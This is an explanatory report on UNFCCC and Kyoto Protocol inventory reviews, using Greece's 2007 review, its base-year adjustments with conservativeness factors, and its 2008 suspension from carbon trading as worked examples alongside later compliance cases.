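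Most of the cement industry's process emissions come from making clinker, the intermediate product that manufacturers grind into cement, because heating limestone drives off CO2. Greece's compilers calculated these emissions by multiplying the tonnes of clinker by a national factor of 0.5428 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. The team that visited Athens had a question about the production figures in Greece's report. When the reviewers fitted a smooth curve to the figures, the series seemed to have two levels, with a jump of 1 million tonnes between 1994 and 1995 that the report did not explain.

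At that factor, producing a million tonnes of clinker emits about 543,000 tonnes of CO2, or 0.5 per cent of Greece's base-year emissions. The jump could have been real, or it could have come from a change in the statistics. If the earlier figures had left out a plant, for instance, Greece's estimate for 1990 would have been too low. The implied emission factor would have looked normal whether or not the jump was real.

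Greek experts explained during the visit that a plant had new owners, who were using more of its existing capacity. The reviewers checked this explanation against production figures for individual plants and found that the increase had occurred at a single plant. They left the estimate unchanged and recommended that Greece include the explanation in its next report, so that later readers would understand the increase.

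The query shows fairly well what a visit adds. A reviewer anywhere could have spotted the jump in the published table, and the Greek compilers could have emailed their explanation, but access to plant-level data let the team test it. The test only compared one set of records with another, so if the plant had misreported its production, the reviewers would probably not have found out.

Oinonen describes a crowded week in which the team worked in the evenings and on Saturday, and met at the end of each day to compare results. The team had access to the inventory archive and the compilers' electronic files. Before leaving, the experts drafted their parts of the report and agreed on a list of potential problems. Oinonen found the Greek compilers helpful and open, although the visit led to Greece's suspension from trading.

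### From provisional findings to a published report

Under decision 13/CP.20, the team gives the country a list of provisional main findings at the end of the review week. The country then has two weeks to send further clarifications. It can point to a document that the team missed or supply an explanation that wasn't available during the review week. It can also argue that an improvement would take too much effort for its effect on the national total, which the team must consider. The findings that remain normally become the basis for the recommendations.

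The rest of the timetable adds up to 20 weeks from the end of the review week (6 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 2):

| Weeks | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | The team writes a draft report |
| 7–10 | The secretariat checks and edits the draft and sends it to the country |
| 11–14 | The country comments |
| 15–18 | The team takes the comments into account and writes the final version |
| 19–20 | The secretariat publishes the report with any written comments from the country |

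If everyone keeps to these limits, a review that ends in early September leads to a published report in late January, about eleven weeks before the next inventory is due. Under the guidelines, teams should also keep the report to 30 pages.

After the visit to Athens, the lead reviewers assembled a first draft from the sector experts' texts, and the team finished the report by email and conference call. The Greek report was 65 pages long and came out on 28 December 2007, eight months after the visit. Some of the extra time and length went on the adjustments, which the Convention's procedure does not include.

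### Silence, repetition and publication

A review team under the Convention can't fine a country or change its figures. It depends on the country for most of its information and can press for improvements only through its report. Some of the rules in decision 13/CP.20 make that report harder to ignore.

If a country neither answers the team's questions nor supplies the data needed to judge its work, the team must assume that the country has not followed the reporting guidelines and must clearly identify the case in its report. Otherwise, a government could escape criticism by withholding evidence. This rule puts the burden of proof on the country, which is the only side that can produce the records. A country worried about secrecy can submit data in confidence instead of refusing.

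A government's silence had more serious effects under the Kyoto Protocol. The team that reviewed Greece proposed replacement figures for part of its inventory, but the government did not say in time whether it accepted them. According to the UNFCCC review report, the Kyoto guidelines counted this as acceptance, and the team applied its own figures.

The guidelines also protect the country from being judged on evidence it can't see. When reviewers find that a country's activity data differ from outside statistics, they should show the country the data they used. If they can't, for example because they don't have permission to share it, they should leave out of the report any recommendation based on the comparison.

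Another rule applies when three successive reviews identify the same issue and the country has not addressed it. The team must then include a prominent paragraph that describes the issue, gives the number of reviews that have raised it and states that the country has not acted. The rule mainly covers doubts about the accuracy or completeness of key categories, and missing sources. Most review reports contain many small recommendations, and a reader outside the field would struggle to tell which matter. The paragraph singles out one that a minister or a journalist might notice.

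This rule is weaker when reviews are less frequent. If reviews took place every year, the warning would appear two years after a team first raised the issue, but the budget has allowed a review only every two years, so the warning takes four years.

The other rules are effective because the reports are published. During the trial period, according to Acosta and colleagues, the secretariat published review reports with the agreement of the country concerned. Decision 13/CP.20 calls for every effort to reach agreement but does not require agreement for publication. A country that still disagrees can't stop the report, but it can explain its position in a separate section. The secretariat then publishes the report with any written comments and sends both to the Conference of the Parties.

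### Late reports and inconsistent teams

Most reports miss the 20-week limit. Only four of the 24 reports from the 2019 reviews met it (Cyprus, Czechia, Sweden and the UK), according to dates published by the secretariat. The report on the United States took 40 weeks. The pandemic may have lengthened some of the delays, but all 24 deadlines had passed by the end of February 2020. In the following year's cycle, five of 25 reports came out on time, and those on Liechtenstein and the European Union had still not appeared by October 2021.

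Ten of the 2019 reports came out after 15 April 2020, when the next inventories were due. The countries knew the main findings from the list they received at the end of the review week, so they could start on improvements without the final text, but other governments and the public had to wait for it. A late report also weakens the next review, because the team has to consider when the report came out before judging whether the country has made enough progress on its recommendations.

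Inconsistency between teams is harder to measure. Different teams can apply the same rules and reach different findings, and a government will have reason to resent a criticism that another country was spared. The lead reviewers meet every year partly to deal with this. In March 2021 they worked through a secretariat paper on points that had caused inconsistency in the 2020 reviews. Their conclusions, which the UNFCCC published that October, don't include the number of reviews affected.

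A country may leave out a source that is below the size limit, but some countries estimated a source for most years and entered "not estimated" only for the years in which it was small enough. The lead reviewers agreed that the exemption has to hold for the whole time series, so teams should treat such gaps as a lack of completeness. They also agreed that when a country still uses a factor from an older IPCC manual, teams should check whether the country has shown that the factor suits its circumstances better, and whether the resulting estimates are accurate and consistent over time.

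The meeting ended without agreement on how to apply the size limit within a category, or on how to review the inventory of the European Union, which compiles the reports of its member states. Until the lead reviewers settle the first question, two countries with the same omission could get different findings.

The secretariat spends four weeks checking a report before it goes to the country, partly to catch such differences. This adds to the delay. In 2021 the lead reviewers asked the secretariat to look for ways to get drafts to countries sooner, including by spending less time on editing and concentrating on substance.

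## Replacing a faulty estimate, with Greece's 1990 emissions as the example

Under the Kyoto Protocol, if a country did not correct a faulty estimate, the review team could calculate a replacement, called an adjustment, which then counted in place of the country's own figure. The team that visited Athens in April 2007 made six adjustments to Greece's emissions for its base year, 1990, which reduced the country's allowance by 25.4 million tonnes. More than a fifth of that reduction came from safety margins, which Greece could have avoided by correcting the figures itself.

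### When a team could make an adjustment

The rules are in decision 20/CMP.1, part of UNFCCC's *Good practice guidance and adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* (2005). A team could adjust an estimate only if data were missing or the compilers had not followed the IPCC's methods. Poor documentation could also start the procedure, since it could keep reviewers from telling whether the compilers had followed the methods. Oinonen lists a lack of transparency among the reasons for all six Greek adjustments.

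The country always had the first chance to fix the problem. In an ordinary annual review, the procedure had four steps:

1. Within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, the team sent the country a list of problems and marked those that would need an adjustment.
2. The country had six weeks to comment and, if the team asked for them, to submit revised estimates.
3. If a problem remained, the team had eight weeks to calculate an adjustment, in consultation with the country, and include it in a draft report.
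4. The country had four weeks to comment on the draft and to accept or reject the adjustment.

If the country rejected the adjustment, the dispute went to the Compliance Committee, the body that dealt with breaches of the Protocol.

Greece answered the list of problems on time, on 8 June 2007, but defended its figures, in several cases by pointing out that they came from official energy statistics. It sent more information on 23 July, but no revised estimates. The team then notified Greece of the adjustments it had calculated. Greece did not reply in time, which counted as acceptance. Oinonen's slides say only that Greece accepted the adjustments.

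Without this rule, a government could have blocked an adjustment by not replying. Delay would have especially helped a country in Greece's position, because a team could adjust base-year figures only during the initial review, which was limited to one year. By staying silent, Greece also permanently gave up its chance to argue its case before the Compliance Committee. A country could later replace an adjustment to its 2008 to 2012 emissions with a better estimate of its own if a review team accepted it, but an adjustment to the base year stayed in force once the country's assigned amount was final.

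### How a team chose the replacement figure

Decision 20/CMP.1 lists five methods in order of preference:

1. Use the IPCC's tier 1 method.
2. Extend the country's own series of estimates from other years.
3. Extend that series with the help of a related statistic, called a driver, such as population.
4. Estimate the emissions from those of another gas or source in the same inventory.
5. Apply an average rate from a group of similar countries.

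Where possible, the team had to replace only the faulty part of an estimate. If the emission factor was wrong but the activity data were sound, it kept the activity data. It preferred national data to international data if the country had already supplied them and they had not caused the problem. Reviewers were not to spend time searching for other national data or to produce new figures themselves. These limits kept the work manageable and gave the team less room to choose a number it favored.

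### The lignite calculation

Lignite, a soft brown coal, fuelled many of Greece's power stations and accounted for almost a third of its base-year emissions. According to the UNFCCC review report, Greece stated that its power stations had burned 288,585.042 terajoules of lignite in 1990 and emitted 35,257.397 gigagrams (thousand tonnes) of CO2. The emission factor was therefore 122.173 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule. Greece's source was a 1993 study by the Public Power Corporation, its largest electricity company, which had analysed lignite samples from different mines and arrived at a factor of 122.

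The reviewers worked out during the visit that the difference came from rounding. The Greek compilers had converted the study's factor into a carbon content, rounded it to 34 tonnes of carbon per terajoule, and converted it back:

34 × 44/12 × 0.98 = 122.173 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule

The 0.98 in this formula is the share of the carbon that burns. Without the rounding, the carbon content would have been about 33.95 tonnes, so the compilers overstated emissions by 0.14 per cent.

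The team asked Greece to redo the estimate with a factor of 122. Greece replied that it had used its own value since 1994 and that this came from the company's measurements. In July it sent a full copy of the study, which the team had already seen in Athens. The team decided that Greece had not justified its factor, and made its own calculation:

288,585.042 TJ × 122 = 35,207.375 Gg

35,207.375 Gg × 0.98 = 34,503.228 Gg

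The 0.98 in the second line has nothing to do with unburned carbon. It is a conservativeness factor, a safety margin that teams applied to adjusted figures. The two lines reduced Greece's estimate by very different amounts:

- Correcting the emission factor: 35,257.397 − 35,207.375 = 50 Gg
- Applying the conservativeness factor: 35,207.375 − 34,503.228 = 704 Gg

About 93 per cent of the cut therefore resulted from poor documentation. If Greece had submitted a revised estimate based on 122 and the team had accepted it, the estimate would have fallen by only 50 Gg. The rounding error reduced Greece's five-year allowance by about 0.3 million units, and the failure to correct it reduced the allowance by another 4.4 million.

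### Why the factor lowers base-year figures and raises later ones

A conservativeness factor lowers an emissions estimate for the base year and raises one for 2008 to 2012, since either change leaves the country with fewer units. If the same problem with lignite had arisen in the inventory for 2010, the team would have multiplied by 1.02 instead of 0.98. For removals, the directions are reversed.

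The size of the factor depends on how uncertain that kind of estimate usually is:

| Usual uncertainty | Factor for base-year emissions | Factor for later emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Over 10% and up to 30% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Over 30% and up to 50% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Over 50% and up to 100% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

The uncertainties come mostly from the IPCC's guidance, and expert judgement fills the gaps. A conservative rule for AI trials would need a similar source of uncertainty estimates. The factors are based on the assumption that the true value follows a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve that never goes below zero. For the base year, the factor sets the adjusted figure at the 25th percentile of that distribution. If the assumptions are right, there is a three in four chance that true emissions were higher than the adjusted figure.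 For later years, the factor sets the adjusted figure at the 75th percentile.

The published numbers fit a simple formula. Each row of the table has a representative uncertainty, U, which is 150 per cent (1.5) for the last row:

base-year factor = (1 + U)^−0.344 = 2.5^−0.344 = 0.73

The factor for later years is the inverse, 1/0.73, or 1.37.

Teams also could not make an adjustment that helped the country. In Athens, the reviewers suspected that Greece had underestimated its landfill methane since 1990 by assuming that the sites captured more of the gas than they did. Raising the 1990 base-year figure would have given Greece more units, so the team left it unchanged and recommended a correction in the next inventory.

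### Nitrous oxide and the other adjustments

The largest cut was to the estimate for nitrous oxide, which forms in small amounts when fuel burns. For solid fuels in the energy industries, Greece used a factor of 15.94 kilograms per terajoule, compared with the IPCC default of 1.4. Greece explained that it had no systematic measurements, so it had taken a value for unspecified uses from CORINAIR, a European system for emissions inventories. In such cases, the IPCC's guidance called for its own default or a regional or national factor. The team used the default and then applied a conservativeness factor of 0.73, reducing the estimate from 1,426 to 91 Gg of CO2 equivalent. The default alone accounted for about 97 per cent of this cut, so the conservativeness factor mattered far less than for lignite.

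In aviation, the number of domestic flights had risen by 71 per cent between 1990 and 2004, but reported fuel use had fallen by 16 per cent. Reviewers had already raised this in 2004 and 2005. The team accepted the fuel figure for 2004 and scaled it back by the number of flights:

17,394 TJ × 118,550 flights / 203,110 flights = 10,152 TJ

Greece had reported 20,602 terajoules for 1990, about twice as much.

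Greece reported exactly the same energy use from household firewood every year from 1990 to 2004. The review team compared this with the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's figures for the amount of wood. For both to be right, a kilogram of Greek firewood would have had to contain nearly as much energy as a kilogram of fuel oil. Greece objected that changing the number would make the inventory inconsistent with its official energy balance.

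The remaining two adjustments were smaller. Relative to the fuel its vehicles used, Greece's estimate of the engine oil they burned was nine times the average for other countries that reported these emissions. The team found that mopeds, whose two-stroke engines burn oil along with petrol, could not explain the difference. The team also concluded that Greece had overestimated the energy in the lignite it used to make ammonia.

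The table divides each cut into the part from new data or methods and the part from the conservativeness factor. All figures are in gigagrams of CO2 equivalent, and rounding affects some sums.

| Source | Reported by Greece | Adjusted | Cut from new data or methods | Cut from conservativeness factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 from lignite in power stations | 35,257 | 34,503 | 50 | 704 |
| Nitrous oxide from solid and liquid fuels | 2,167 | 133 | 1,985 | 49 |
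| Domestic aviation | 1,469 | 594 | 745 | 130 |
| Household firewood (methane and nitrous oxide) | 298 | 95 | 182 | 21 |
| Engine oil in road vehicles | 143 | 30 | 111 | 2 |
| Lignite for ammonia | 482 | 395 | 79 | 8 |
| Total | 39,817 | 35,750 | 3,153 | 914 |

### The effect on Greece's allowance

The adjustments lowered Greece's base-year emissions by 3.7 per cent, from 111,054 to 106,987 Gg. The members of the European Union had divided their joint Kyoto target among themselves, and Greece's share allowed it to emit 25 per cent more than in its base year. Its assigned amount for the five years was therefore:

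- As Greece calculated it: 111.054 million tonnes × 1.25 × 5 = 694.1 million tonnes
- After the adjustments: 106.987 million tonnes × 1.25 × 5 = 668.7 million tonnes

Cutting the estimate of Greece's 1990 emissions by about 4.1 million tonnes left Greece with 25.4 million fewer units. The conservativeness factors accounted for 5.7 million of these. The adjustments did not cause Greece's suspension from trading.

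The lower base year also made Greece's target look harder to meet. By Greece's own figures, its 2004 emissions were 23.9 per cent above the base year, just inside the limit of 25 per cent. They were 28.6 per cent above the adjusted base year. This second comparison is somewhat unfair to Greece, because the team adjusted only the base year and the 2004 figure may contain some of the same overestimates. But Greece now had a reason to find and correct them, since lower reported emissions in later years would help it stay within its allowance.

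### Whether the replacement is more accurate

A default can be less accurate than the figure it replaces. The IPCC's default for lignite, about 99 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule after allowing for unburned carbon, would have put Greece's lignite emissions at 28,621 Gg, 19 per cent below the estimate based on samples from Greek mines. Greece would have received over 40 million fewer units, even before any safety margin was applied. The team did not use the default because national data take preference.

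For nitrous oxide, the default factor was probably an improvement on Greece's own. Greece called its factor highly uncertain and had not based it on measurements in Greek power stations. Even if the true factor were 150 per cent above the default, it would be 3.5 kilograms per terajoule, less than a quarter of what Greece used.

The aviation case is less clear. Scaling by flights assumes that an average flight used as much fuel in 1990 as in 2004. But passenger numbers rose by only 40 per cent, much less than the number of flights, so the average flight in 1990 carried more people and may have used a larger aircraft. Scaling by passengers instead would give about 12,400 terajoules for 1990. That is still 40 per cent below Greece's figure, so Greece probably overestimated, but it is well above the 8,325 terajoules that the team used after applying the conservativeness factor.

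The ammonia adjustment may have made the estimate worse. Greece had reported 482 Gg, and the review team replaced this with 395 Gg. The review report mentions another IPCC method, which multiplies the amount of ammonia produced by a standard factor and gives 470 Gg. If that method is more accurate, Greece's original figure was closer to the truth, though the adjustment changed Greece's total emissions by less than 0.1 per cent.

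A country could defend a figure that a review team wanted to replace, as Slovakia did in 2012. According to UNFCCC's *Decision on a disagreement whether to apply adjustments to inventories* (2012), a team recommended 14 adjustments to Slovakia's emissions for 2008 and 2009. Nine concerned road transport, where Slovakia had not explained the values it had put into a computer model. Slovakia explained them at a hearing in July 2012, and the enforcement branch of the Compliance Committee dropped all nine adjustments. Slovakia accepted the other five, which concerned industrial gases that it had reported as not occurring, although they were common in neighbouring countries.

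The branch found Slovakia's explanation transparent enough, which does not prove that the road figures were accurate. But the team would have replaced the figures only because it lacked an explanation that Slovakia was able to give. Experts who advised the branch, including one from the review team, said that adequate answers during the review would have made the adjustments unnecessary.

Governments intended adjustments partly as an incentive to report properly, and UNFCCC rules state that an adjustment does not replace a country's duty to produce its own estimates. But the incentive was badly matched to the seriousness of the error. The conservativeness factor applied to the whole estimate, so the amount lost depended mainly on the size of the source. Greece lost 704 Gg to the factor because of a rounding error of 0.14 per cent, but only 49 Gg for nitrous oxide emission factors that were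 roughly 8 to 18 times the defaults. A review team could use a different factor if it judged the result too conservative and explained why, but the reviewers of Greece's lignite estimate used the standard factor.

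## How Greece was suspended from carbon trading in 2008 and readmitted

On 17 April 2008 the enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol's Compliance Committee barred Greece from trading carbon units because the government could not show that it still had a working organisation for compiling its inventory. The decision had nothing to do with how much Greece emitted or with the six estimates that reviewers had replaced. Greece was the first country to lose the right to trade, and it regained that right 210 days later, on 13 November.

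### The staff the reviewers could not meet

Until 2007 the Greek environment ministry paid the National Observatory of Athens to do the technical work on the inventory. Reviewers visiting Athens in April 2007 learned that the contract would end that year and that the ministry would take over the work. They asked who would do what, and how the Observatory would pass on its knowledge. They also asked to meet the people taking over, but according to the UNFCCC review report, the meeting did not take place.

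Parts of the system were in good order. Greece had a ministry with overall responsibility, a procedure for approving the inventory and a central archive, and the Observatory had given the ministry two master files for the latest submission. But the documents Greece supplied mostly described the system as it had been under the Observatory. After the visit, Greece named the ministry division that would do the work and described its structure. Greece said it was in a transitional period and would send the remaining information afterwards.

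The Protocol's rules require a country to maintain its national system as well as set one up, so asking to wait until the transition was over was not an adequate answer. Greece's next inventory, covering 2005, was due on 15 April 2007, a week before the visit, but arrived seven months late, on 23 November.

*Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year* (Lialios, 2008), an article in the newspaper Kathimerini, traces the trouble to 2002, when Greece ratified the Protocol and chose to outsource the inventory instead of building up a team of experts in the ministry. According to the article, the ministry did nothing to keep the work going when the contract ran out. The rules allowed outsourcing, and Greece later regained its trading rights with another contractor doing much of the work.

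### Who raised the problem and who decided the case

The review team had no power to suspend Greece. It could only list the problem in its report as a "question of implementation", the formal term for an unresolved problem that a team passes to the Compliance Committee. A government could also raise such a question about itself, or about another country if it had evidence.

The Committee had two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch gave advice and early warnings, while the enforcement branch decided whether an Annex I country was breaking the rules and applied the consequences. Governments settled the details in Montreal in December 2005, based on a draft, UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005). The draft gave the enforcement branch one member from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states,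 two from Annex I countries and two from other countries. Members served in a personal capacity, and those in the enforcement branch had to have legal experience.

The members first had to try to reach consensus. If they failed, a decision needed three-fourths of the votes, including majorities of both the members from Annex I countries and the other members. Members from Annex I countries normally held four of the ten seats, so two of them could block a decision that the other eight supported. The branch judged only Annex I countries, so the voting rule gave them considerable protection against a hostile majority.

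The procedure gave the accused country several other safeguards:

- The branch first checked that the question had enough evidence behind it, was not trivial and rested on an actual requirement of the Protocol.
- The country could see the information before the branch and comment on it in writing.
- It could ask for a hearing, normally in public, and bring its own experts.
- The branch had to give reasons, and issued a preliminary finding to which the country could respond before a final decision.

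Reviewers and judges were not completely separate. In February 2008 the branch invited four experts to advise it on Greece, and two of them, Paul Filliger and Teemu Oinonen, had belonged to the team that raised the question. They were best placed to explain what had happened in Athens, but they were also defending their own report. The other two, from Ghana and Moldova, had not taken part in the review.

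### From the review report to the suspension

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2007 | The review report, with its question of implementation, goes to the secretariat |
| 22 January 2008 | The enforcement branch votes 9–0 to take up the case |
| 4–5 March | Hearing in Bonn |
| 6 March | Preliminary finding of non-compliance, by consensus |
| 8 April | The branch receives Greece's further defence |
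| 17 April | Final decision, by 8 votes to 1 |
| 16 July | Greece submits a plan to fix the problem |
| 7 October | The branch finds the plan inadequate |
| 17 October | The report of a new in-country review appears |
| 27 October | Greece submits a revised plan and asks for readmission |
| 13 November | The branch readmits Greece, by consensus |

Cases about the right to trade followed a faster timetable than others. Greece had four weeks instead of ten to make its first written submission. The final decision came less than four months after the review report, which had taken more than twice as long.

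The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) includes a list of questions that the branch sent its experts in advance. The branch asked what standard of competence inventory staff had to meet, what "capacity for timely performance" meant and how to measure it, and whether all review teams judged national systems in the same way. It was asking these basic questions after reviewers had already found Greece to be breaking the rules. The rules required a country to have competent staff and to finish on time, but evidently left a good deal to each team's judgement.

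At the hearing, the two members of the review team said that the arrangements for maintaining the inventory were unclear, that Greece had not explained how the Observatory would transfer its knowledge, and that the team had been unable to meet the new staff. Greece's deputy environment minister came to Bonn. According to Lialios, the ministry had by then set up its own unit for Kyoto matters and, in February, signed a contract with the chemical engineering department of the National Technical University of Athens.

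But this was the second transfer of technical work in about a year. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) explains that the same concerns applied to the transfer from the ministry to the new contractor. The branch acknowledged Greece's progress but still had doubts about the staff's competence, their ability to finish on time and what would happen at the next change. The experts advised that reviewers visit Greece again and examine an inventory the new system had produced.

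The branch concluded that Greece had been in breach when the reviewers completed their report and had not yet supplied enough information to show that it had solved the problem. Greece had to prove that the new system worked, so the branch reached the second conclusion without finding the system defective.

The branch declared Greece non-compliant, gave it three months to submit a plan, and made it ineligible for Kyoto's trading mechanisms until it resolved the question.

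René Lefeber, who held the seat for Western Europe and allied countries, cast the only vote against. He had voted to take up the case in January and joined the consensus in March, so something in Greece's last submission or in the discussion may have changed his mind. The decision gives no reason for his vote. Later that year the branch agreed that members could have an explanation of a dissenting vote published with the meeting report.

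### Greece's defence

In its written defence of April 2008, Greece (2008) argued mainly that it had been treated unequally. It had read the review reports on other Annex I countries and found national systems that were not fully established, had too few staff, lacked quality checks or were in the middle of a transition. In one case, reviewers had found no documented procedures for planning or preparing the inventory. None of these reports had led to a question of implementation. Greece wrote that the reviewers had accepted late improvements even when the only evidence was a set of draft regulations.

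Greece did not name the countries, which makes the comparison hard to check, and its complaint did not show that its own system worked. By October 2008, the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee had received 36 reports on countries' initial reviews, and only those on Greece and Canada had raised a question. But the Committee shared the general concern, warning that inconsistent reviews and a shortage of experts might seriously compromise the review work on which it depended. A year later, its *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2009) noted that two countries in enforcement cases had now raised the issue.

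As a remedy, the enforcement branch eventually proposed that review teams list every problem in their reports, state whether it concerned a mandatory requirement, and explain any decision not to raise an unresolved problem of that kind as a question. With such explanations for every country, Greece could have shown whether its reviewers had been unusually strict.

The preliminary finding called for a new in-country review before the branch could judge whether Greece now complied. Greece also pointed out that the secretariat could not arrange one in time for the final decision, which the rules required shortly after Greece's reply. This was probably the best argument in its defence, because the branch would have to decide without the evidence it considered necessary, whatever Greece had done since the previous April.

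The advisers had not all been equally doubtful. William Kojo Agyemang-Bonsu, the expert from Ghana, had said at the hearing that the new system "should be able to produce a reliable inventory", and Greece complained that the preliminary finding did not mention his view. Greece added that the EU's own inventory system gave further assurance and that the Observatory had finished transferring its knowledge to the new team with a seminar. It also said that it was on track to meet its emissions target, but even if true, this was irrelevant to whether its national system met the rules.

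### Why an inventory submitted on time was not enough

Greece submitted its 2008 inventory on time and argued that this alone proved that the system was running and that the staff were competent and could meet a deadline. The branch rejected the argument two days after the due date, stating that punctual submission "by itself does not demonstrate compliance" with the rules on national systems.

An inventory submitted on time shows only that someone produced the tables once. A capable contractor could do this from the Observatory's spreadsheets even if the ministry could not explain the methods, correct an error or continue the work after the contract ended. The Observatory itself had delivered the 2006 submission, but the next year's was seven months late. No review team had yet examined the new inventory, so the branch did not know how good it was.

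The decision was therefore about whether other countries could rely on Greece's future reports. Under this test, a country could in principle lose its trading rights even if every figure it had submitted was correct.

### The rejected plan and the second review

Greece submitted its plan on 16 July, just within the three months. The branch had asked for measures that would keep the national system going through changes of staff or contractor, and for arrangements to support a new review visit. It assessed the plan only at its next meeting, 12 weeks later. It decided that the plan contained too little information on these points and asked for another. The Committee then proposed a rule under which the branch would try to assess such plans within four weeks, and the country would have to address each required element in a separate section.

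Ten days after the branch rejected the plan, the secretariat published the report of the new in-country review. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X* (2008) relied heavily on this report, which answered all three concerns the earlier reviewers had described in March.

| Concern at the hearing in March | What the new review found |
|---|---|
| Unclear arrangements for continuing the work | The arrangements were fully operational. The contractor had a five-year contract, ministry staff took part in the work, and deputies could cover for staff who left |
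| No information on the transfer of knowledge | The transfer of information and data to the new team was complete, and the ministry had procedures for archiving everything |
| No chance to meet the new staff | The reviewers discussed all aspects of the system in depth with the staff concerned |

The reviewers also judged the 2008 inventory much better than earlier ones and raised no new question of implementation. Greece submitted a revised plan and asked for readmission on 27 October, and the branch agreed 17 days later.

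Agyemang-Bonsu's view of the new system in March therefore turned out to be right, though that does not mean the branch should have relied on it, since he was judging a contract and a presentation that were only weeks old. But Greece probably spent part of its suspension waiting for a review to be organised, after the fault had been fixed. A country that has fixed its problem needs a quick way to prove it, and the Kyoto procedure took much longer to check whether Greece had improved than to suspend it.

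### What the suspension cost Greece

The suspension covered emissions trading between countries and two other mechanisms, through which a country could earn units by paying for projects that cut emissions in another industrialised country or in a developing one. A country could lose access to one mechanism and keep another, depending on which requirement it had failed to meet, according to the book chapter *EC Compliance with the International Climate Regime*. The Irish Times reported in *Greece suspended from carbon trading* that one track stayed open to Greece for deals with former communist countries.

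Press reports disagreed about whether Greek companies could still trade. The Irish Times reported that they could still take part in the EU's carbon market. Lialios cited a senior European Commission official who said that Greek companies, including the Public Power Corporation, could not trade. Lialios also wrote that 152 Greek industries were in the system and that even experts disagreed, because there was no precedent. The branch's decision refers only to Greece as a country, not to companies.

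Either way, the direct cost was probably small. Greece's emissions in 2006 were about 26 per cent above their 1990 level, compared with a limit of 25 per cent, so it had little need to buy units and few to sell. The Public Power Corporation belonged to three carbon funds but had not yet made any transactions. Greece also had until after 2012 to balance its accounts, so losing access for seven months of the first year left it plenty of time. Lialios noted that the real danger was the problem lasting until the end of the period, when firms without enough units could face fines of up to 100 euros per tonne.

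He described the suspension as lasting three months, but three months was the deadline for the plan. The decision set no end date for the suspension, which gave Greece a reason to act quickly even though it did not need the carbon market at the time.

The political damage was greater. The environmental group WWF Greece had made the problem public, and the ministry attacked the group in response. The EU's environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, was Greek, and he was trying to persuade China and the United States to cut their emissions while his own country was breaking the reporting rules. The European Commission was also preparing warning letters, because breaking Kyoto's rules also broke EU law. The ministry signed its new contract in February, after the branch took up the case but before it imposed any penalty. Embarrassment and the threat of suspension therefore seem to have achieved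 at least as much as the suspension itself.

### The cases that followed

Canada's case overlapped with Greece's, and at least five more countries came before the branch in the next few years. The main record of the later cases is the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2011). The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol* gives the date of Romania's readmission.

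| Country | Problem | Decision of the branch | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No working registry of emission units | June 2008: case dropped | No suspension |
| Croatia | Calculation of its assigned amount and of the reserve of units it had to hold | November 2009: non-compliance | Appealed in January 2010, withdrew the appeal in August 2011 and asked for readmission |
| Bulgaria | National system | June 2010: non-compliance | Readmitted in February 2011 |
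| Romania | National system | August 2011: non-compliance | Readmitted in July 2012 |
| Ukraine | National system | October 2011: non-compliance | Further proceedings in 2011–12 |
| Lithuania | National system and reporting | October 2011: case taken up | Further proceedings in 2011–12 |

Counting Greece, five of these seven cases concerned national systems, and none concerned a country that had exceeded its emissions limit. Suspension probably threatened Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania more than it threatened Greece, because those four countries had spare units to sell after their emissions fell steeply following the end of central planning.

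Canada avoided suspension because it could prove in time that it had a working registry. It had started buying the system only in July 2007, and the registry was not ready when the review report came out in April 2008. An independent technical assessment found it sufficiently compliant on 12 June, two days before the hearing, and the branch dropped the case. Greece could not use a similar test, because only another visit could settle the doubts about its staff.

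Although the finding carried no penalty, Canada objected to the sentence in the decision concluding that it had been in breach when the review report appeared. Canada argued that the rules allowed the branch to decide whether a country *is* in compliance, not whether it *was*, and asked the branch to delete the sentence. The branch's chairperson replied that the case was closed, and the Committee printed Canada's objection in its annual report.

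Croatia's dispute was about the size of its allowance. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*, Croatia had added 3.5 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to its base-year emissions, which the review team considered contrary to the rules. Croatia's target was 95 per cent of the base year, so over five years the addition raised its allowance by 3.5 million × 0.95 × 5, or about 16.6 million units. Croatia appealed to the meeting of all the Protocol's Parties and declined to submit a plan while it waited. The Parties began to consider the appeal but did not finish, and Croatia withdrew it after 19 months.

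The later cases also exposed practical weaknesses in the branch. It issued its preliminary finding on Ukraine late because it could not assemble enough members for a valid meeting. Ukraine then asked to postpone the next meeting because the officials who had to attend were also needed that week for a review of its new inventory. Too few members voted for the delay. Review reports could also be late. The question about the inventory that Lithuania submitted in 2010 did not reach the Committee until September 2011. Members still had no legal immunity for their work at that time, although the Committee had repeatedly asked governments for it.

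### Canada's withdrawal and the limits of enforcement

Canada's Kyoto target for 2008 to 2012 was an average of 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions. In October 2011 the facilitative branch noted that the latest review of Canada's inventory pointed to a potential problem in meeting this commitment. The branch had a similar concern about Italy and agreed to keep considering both countries at future meetings.

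Two months later, Canada gave notice that it was leaving the Protocol, as the treaty allowed. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, a few weeks before the end of the five-year period. Canada's inventory for 2012 was not due until April 2014, so the enforcement branch never had the complete figures it needed to judge whether Canada had met its target.

The penalty for missing a target was weak even for a country that stayed in the treaty. *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* (Gillenwater 2010) explains that such a country would lose 1.3 units from its next allowance for every tonne it emitted over its limit. This mattered only if the country had a next allowance, and when the paper was written, governments had not agreed on any targets after 2012. A country could also try to negotiate a more generous target to make up for the loss. Canada did not take on a second target, so it had no future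 allowance to subtract from.

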